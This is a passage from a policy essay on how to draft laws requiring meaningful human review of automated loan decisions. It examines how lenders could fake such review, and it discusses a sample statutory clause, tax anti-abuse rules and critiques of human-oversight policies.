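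The analogy could also create the scapegoats that Chiodo and colleagues want to prevent. A tired or careless clerk has materially increased the risk too, so if the Act's rule covered everyone who did so, an applicant could claim the full amount from the clerk. Any such rule should apply only to organisations.

Htin would help claimants differently, by presuming that a developer was negligent if its system caused a harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This spares the claimant the nearly impossible task of proving negligence, but it lets the developer rebut the presumption with paperwork alone.

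Medical science couldn't supply the missing evidence in the asbestos cases, but a lender can usually keep the records needed for a replay. If it chose not to keep them, a court would have little reason to let it share the liability with its supplier on the ground that nobody can tell what happened.

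## Writing a rule that resists evasion

Dividing liability for a sham review comes too late to help an applicant who needed the loan last month. Lawmakers would do better to write the requirement so that a sham isn't worth setting up, and they can write it precisely or broadly. Lawyers call a precise requirement, such as "A reviewer must spend ten minutes on each file", a rule, because it settles in advance what counts. They call a broad one, such as "Human involvement must be meaningful", a standard, which leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether the lender did enough.

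Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to do the thinking beforehand, but less work to apply. Rules therefore save work overall when conduct happens often and in much the same form, as loan refusals do. A lender that refuses 200 people a day makes 50,000 such decisions in 250 working days, and it would be wasteful to argue about the word "meaningful" in every dispute.

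A precise rule also lets a lender see the least it must do to comply. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), used the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. British company law, for example, once defined a subsidiary by shareholdings and control of the board. Advisers designed companies that a parent controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, which kept their debts out of the group's accounts. A ten-minute rule invites the same evasion, since a lender can comply by leaving each file open for ten minutes.

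A standard has no such precise limit, but McBarnet and Whelan doubted that this would last. Companies press for guidance on what a broad phrase means, regulators supply it, and the guidance gives advisers new limits to work around. "Meaningful human involvement" is already partly specified, with five criteria in the British draft guidance and three conditions in California.

### A remedy from tax law

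Tax authorities have long experience of creative compliance. The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme even if the scheme satisfies every detailed provision. The rule applies only if gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the scheme and the scheme is abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Signs of abuse include contrived steps, an intention to exploit a gap in the provisions, and a result at odds with the policy behind them. An independent panel gives its opinion first, and the courts must take it into account. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

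The double use of "reasonable" protects ordinary tax planning. The rule does not apply to an arrangement that a sensible person could defend, even if the tax authority disagrees.

A data protection regulator could use a similar rule against a lender that lets applications lapse instead of refusing them, or that rearranges the stages of its process so that nobody has to read the rejected files. But the tax rule would need changes. It requires a motive, which a test of human involvement shouldn't. It also makes the tax authority prove abuse, which would be hard for a regulator when the lender holds the evidence. And it works partly because the detailed tax provisions show what Parliament wanted, while the law on automated decisions has little more than a phrase to show this. Even a well-adapted rule would be slow to apply, so it would be better for challenging an unusual process design than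 for checking each day whether a clerk read the files.

### What each drafting device blocks and costs

The rule's ordinary wording has to provide most of the protection against evasion. The simplest approach is to require a reviewer to meet every condition. Otherwise a lender can use easier conditions to make up for a harder one, such as by presenting its clerks' training certificates when they never opened the files. But each added condition also gives an honest lender another way to fail. If it can document each of five conditions for 95% of its files, and the gaps are independent, it can document all five for only about 77%.

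Requiring someone to review every case before the decision takes effect rules out relying on spot checks or on appeals after the fact. The government already reads the UK Act this way. In a debate republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister Lord Vallance endorsed the regulator's view that someone with discretion to alter the decision must review it before it applies. This requirement is the most burdensome, since it brings back the 33 hours of reading a day. Applicants would also face the longer waits and uneven treatment that Sargeant and colleagues associate with manual review.

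A rule can require that the reviewer's answer be able to change the result. This addresses both bulk sign-off and systems that ignore the reviewer's answer. Inspectors need access to the software to check compliance, and the drafter has to specify which changes count. Otherwise, a lender could comply by letting the clerk turn any refusal into a loan offer of £50.

A ban on questions that the system can answer itself would exclude pointless questions, but it would also disqualify a careful clerk whose verdicts the system can predict. Counting only questions on which honest and competent reviewers could disagree avoids this problem. Some borderline cases would remain uncertain, and a regulator might need expert reviewers to show how much disagreement there is.

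A purpose clause states what a rule is for, which helps courts apply it to arrangements that no drafter foresaw. In December 2024 Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, challenged the government's lawyers to open the data bill with principles that the courts would have to follow, as Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) records. A month later the Lords rejected, by 112 votes to 79, an amendment that would have added five principles for AI used in automated decisions, including fairness, transparency and accountability, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). These principles would have done little to prevent sham reviews, because a lender that signs off refusals in bulk could claim to have had due regard to all five.

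A narrower purpose clause would be more useful. It could say that each applicant should get either a person's judgement or the safeguards for automated decisions. A court might still hesitate to let that purpose override clear words elsewhere in the law, and the lender could point to the Act's other aim of letting organisations automate with confidence.

Under a presumption of automation, a decision counts as solely automated unless the organisation can show otherwise from its records. This stops a lender from relying on a general claim that its staff check everything. But it also treats an honest lender's decisions as solely automated if its clerks read carefully but wrote nothing down. A greater worry is that the presumption favours whoever keeps the best records, and a lender can fabricate records.

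### Britain's power to redefine involvement

Lawmakers can also delegate the power to update the definition as new forms of sham involvement appear. Article 22D of the UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows a minister to make regulations stating when there "is, or is not" meaningful human involvement. The minister must consult the regulator, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* reports that the reasons offered for the power were constantly emerging technologies and changing expectations in society.

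Members of the Lords asked why the Act itself shouldn't define "meaningful human involvement". Vallance answered that when involvement becomes meaningful depends on the context. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that defining such a crucial term was a significant policy decision that a minister shouldn't make alone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. One of his amendments would have required a definition within six months of the Act's passing, or clear reasons for having none, according to the explanatory statement that UK Parliament published. Article 22D contains no such deadline. Holmes, a Conservative peer, objected that the minister's power was the bill's only way to clarify the term.

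The words "is, or is not" mean that a minister could weaken the test as easily as strengthen it, for example by declaring that releasing refusals in batches counts as involvement after earlier regulations said it never does. Public Law Project therefore asked, in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, for a minimum that regulations could not lower. The reviewer would need competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data. The charity noted that Baroness Jones, who later helped take the bill through the Lords as a minister, had proposed the same minimum while in opposition.

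When the Lords debated a related amendment on reviewers' competence and authority, Vallance replied that the regulator's guidance already covered both. But guidance can't stop a minister from making regulations that depart from it. Public Law Project overstated the danger when it described this power as operating without parliamentary scrutiny. Parliament does scrutinise regulations, but it can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them.

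The proposed minimum would also need a condition on conduct, because a clerk can have all four qualities without opening a file. The rule would be safer if ministers could add only to the arrangements that don't count as involvement, and adding to those that do required a new Act. But organisations with a new and genuine form of review would then have to wait for Parliament to recognise it.

### The tests side by side

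The table shows which tests detect which kinds of sham human involvement, as a guide to drafting a clause. The legal tests are the British and Californian conditions. A query is real if its answer changes the set of possible results. A gate is a person without whom no decision can be made. The human share measures how far outcomes depart unpredictably from the system's output.

| Test case | Legal tests | Real query? | Gate? | Human share |
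|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sign-off | Fails | No | Yes | 0 |
| Veto window | Fails for unread files | No, if the clerk can only stop a refusal | No: switch | 0 if the clerk never steps in |
| Pointless question | Fails | Yes, through a false answer | Yes, if the system waits | 0 if the answers are truthful |
| Ignored answer | Fails in the UK; arguable in California | No | Yes, if the system waits | 0 |
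| Early filter | Passes for the 800; fails for the 200 if the filter evaluates them | Yes for the 800; none for the 200 | Yes for the 800; no for the 200 | About 0.67 overall, if the clerk refuses a quarter of the 800 |
| Careful agreement | Passes | Yes | Yes, if refusals wait | 0 to 0.04 |

The legal tests do best on these six cases. The query test makes one clear mistake, on the pointless question. The gate test can accept three shams, and careful agreement scores about the same as the shams on the human share.

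The comparison makes the legal tests look better than they are, because it assumes that someone knows what the clerk did. Only the legal tests should distinguish the careful clerk from one who has the same powers but reads nothing, and an inspector still has to discover that the files went unread. The query test depends on the software, which is easier to examine. A good clause would therefore use the legal conditions for what the reviewer does with a file and the query test for what the system does with the answer. The human share is at most a reason to look more closely.

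### A sample clause and three ways around it

The following clause is an illustration and isn't law anywhere. The reviewer's qualities come mainly from the Public Law Project's minimum, and the duty to consider evidence comes from California and Colorado. The conditions on the reviewer's answer adapt the definition by Chiodo and colleagues, and the fifth subsection adapts the tax rule.

> 1. The purpose of this section is to give everyone affected by a significant decision either the judgement of a person who has considered their case or the safeguards for automated decisions.
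> 2. A decision has meaningful human involvement only if, before it takes effect, a reviewer with the competence, training and authority to change it:
>    - (a) considers the relevant evidence about the person concerned;
>    - (b) answers a kind of question on which honest and competent reviewers could disagree; and
>    - (c) could have given that person a materially different result by answering differently.
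> 3. "Decision" includes any score, ranking or filter that settles a person's result before a reviewer considers the case.
> 4. A decision counts as solely automated unless the organisation's records show that the decision met subsection 2.
> 5. A court or regulator must disregard any step that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable way to serve the purpose in subsection 1.
> 6. Ministers may by regulations add conditions to subsection 2 but may not remove any.

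The clause sorts the six test cases correctly. Careful agreement passes. Bulk sign-off fails 2(a), and so does the veto window for every unread file. The pointless question fails 2(b), and the ignored answer fails 2(c). Subsection 3 catches the filter that discards 200 applicants.

A lender determined to evade the clause would look for an assumption behind it, such as that each applicant's file contains enough evidence for a meaningful review. Suppose the lender stops collecting bank statements and keeps only the few figures that its model uses. A clerk could then consider all the evidence about an applicant in 20 seconds and finish the day's 200 refusals in 67 minutes. The lender could call this good practice, because data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. The drafter could respond by requiring lenders to let applicants add evidence before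 the decision, which would give the clerk information that the model hadn't used.

The lender could also keep the full files and use a language model to write the clerk's reasons. Each record would mention the right payslip and debt, and the clerk would only have to click "accept". No wording in subsection 4 can prevent this, since the records would look better than those of a busy clerk who reads everything. The regulator would have to test whether the clerk notices errors.

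The lender could also leave the clerk's authority intact but discourage the clerk from using it. A dashboard might rank clerks by speed and warn anyone who overturns more refusals than their colleagues. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024), Lord Knight raised the problem of reviewers who are themselves managed by algorithms. The clause could forbid penalties for reviewers who disagree with the system, but a lender might still give permanent jobs to the clerks who agreed most often.

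Each repair adds words and a new boundary to exploit, much as McBarnet and Whelan would have predicted. But the drafter doesn't have to close every gap, because a rule can work if the cheapest sham that passes it costs nearly as much as obeying the law. Bulk sign-off took the lender a few minutes a day, and the thin file takes 67 minutes. If ten refused applicants a day asked for human intervention and each request took ten minutes, that safeguard would take an hour and 40 minutes. The lender would then be taking a legal risk to save about half an hour of a clerk's time a day, plus the cost of sending notices and handling objections.

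Lawmakers can also narrow the gap by reducing the legal burden of admitting that a decision is automated. Baroness Jones told the Lords that the old Article 22 was unclear and led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*. The lack of clarity was probably only part of the problem. Now that most automated decisions require safeguards instead of an exception to a ban, a lender has less to gain from pretending that a human was meaningfully involved, but applicants have lost the ban's protection.

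### Green's argument against oversight rules

Better drafting assumes that a reviewer who really tries can protect people. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes this. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee public bodies' algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

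1. These policies let a government agency use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person oversees each one.
2. That protects the public only if people can do the overseeing.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform any of the functions that the policies expect of them.
4. So the policies don't provide the protection they promise.
5. They do provide reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame junior staff for the harm.
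6. So the policies legitimise the very systems they were supposed to keep in check.

If the third premise is right, a perfect definition of involvement would remove the shams without affecting the main problem. As further support, Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but improved it where the AI wasn't. A lender's clerk might therefore add errors when judging ordinary credit risk and remove them when a file contains something that the model can't read.

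The third premise is thus too sweeping as a claim about every task, though it is a good reason not to assume that review works. The fifth depends on what agencies would do without these policies, which is hard to observe. Some would presumably drop a controversial algorithm if they couldn't promise that a person would check it, while others would use it with nobody checking. The Public Law Project agrees that a human in the loop is no panacea, but describes it as a safety net now in use. It notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect benefit fraud.

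Green wants agencies to justify algorithms before using them. He wouldn't ban government algorithms or abandon human oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first stage, even with human oversight.

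This proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it would reveal case files with too little information or dashboards that hinder review before they affected anyone. However, it is open to creative compliance, since an agency can commission a flattering study of its best reviewers. It also suits public bodies better than lenders, which have no voters to consult and may update their models several times a year. A regulator could still require lenders to show that their reviewers catch errors before using those reviewers to claim exemption from the rules.

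### Saying what the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace many bad rules to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine, add a person to compensate for it, and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. The pair may instead have the weaknesses of both and make new errors, as when a car hands control to its driver moments before a crash.

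"Humans in the Loop" argues that a law should first state why it wants a person there, and it lists nine possible roles. A person might correct errors, act as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry responsibility. A person might also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, or keep a job. The ninth role is the "stand-in", who serves as proof that someone has addressed the risk, whether or not the stand-in can affect anything.

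Lawyers can disagree about the same clerk because they may have different roles from the list in mind. A clerk who signs off on decisions in bulk slows the system down and can stop it in an emergency, so the clerk might satisfy a law meant to provide a backstop, but would not satisfy one meant to have someone correct individual errors. "Meaningful" doesn't specify the role, so a lender can choose the one its clerk already fills.

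Crootof and colleagues would then regulate the whole system, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For the lender, this might mean limits on the number of files per shift, rules about what the screen shows first, and regular tests of whether clerks catch mistakes. The approach needs regulators who understand each industry in detail. It also produces many precise rules, each of which a lender could satisfy narrowly while avoiding its purpose, although a lender that met all of them would have trouble making human review a complete sham.

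### The same duties with or without a person

The most direct way to stop evasion is to remove the reward for it. If a lender owed every refused applicant the same duties whether or not a person took part in the decision, it would gain nothing by adding a clerk who does no real review. Canada's directive for federal departments already covers systems that only assist an official.

In Britain, *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025), written for the Open Rights Group, recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. Clement-Jones proposed covering "predominantly" automated ones. Vallance replied that such decisions already include meaningful human involvement, and that the change would create uncertainty and might deter organisations from using beneficial systems. Clement-Jones had already disputed the first point because the bill didn't define meaningful involvement. But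 Vallance was right about the uncertainty. "Predominantly" moves the threshold without removing it, and lenders would soon argue about whether a score that counted for 49% of a decision predominated.

If the law removed the threshold altogether, a credit union whose manager decides every loan by hand would owe its members the same notices as a bank that automates everything. The law could exempt decisions made without software, but lawyers would then argue about what counts as software.

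A bigger drawback is that organisations would lose their legal incentive to keep people involved. Suppose an honest lender now pays for 33 hours of reading a day, partly to stay outside the rules. If the reading no longer kept it outside them, the lender might stop and wait for people to complain. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials. At that rate, the lender would review ten of its 200 refusals. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, and the people who complain are no more likely than the others to have been wrongly refused, those ten reviews would include one wrong refusal on average. Careful clerks reading all 200 files might have caught most of the 20.

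That loss occurs only at lenders that would have paid for real review. A lender that signed off refusals in bulk gives up nothing of value, and its applicants gain safeguards. Which effect is larger depends on how many lenders are honest and how many sham reviews the regulator catches, and nobody has good figures for either.

Lawmakers could keep some of the incentive for real human review while removing most of the reward for a sham. Every applicant whom a system scored would get notice of the scoring, an explanation and a chance to add evidence. Only the right to a fresh human review would depend on whether a person had really reviewed the case before the decision. A sham review would save the lender at most the hour and 40 minutes a day it takes to review ten files.
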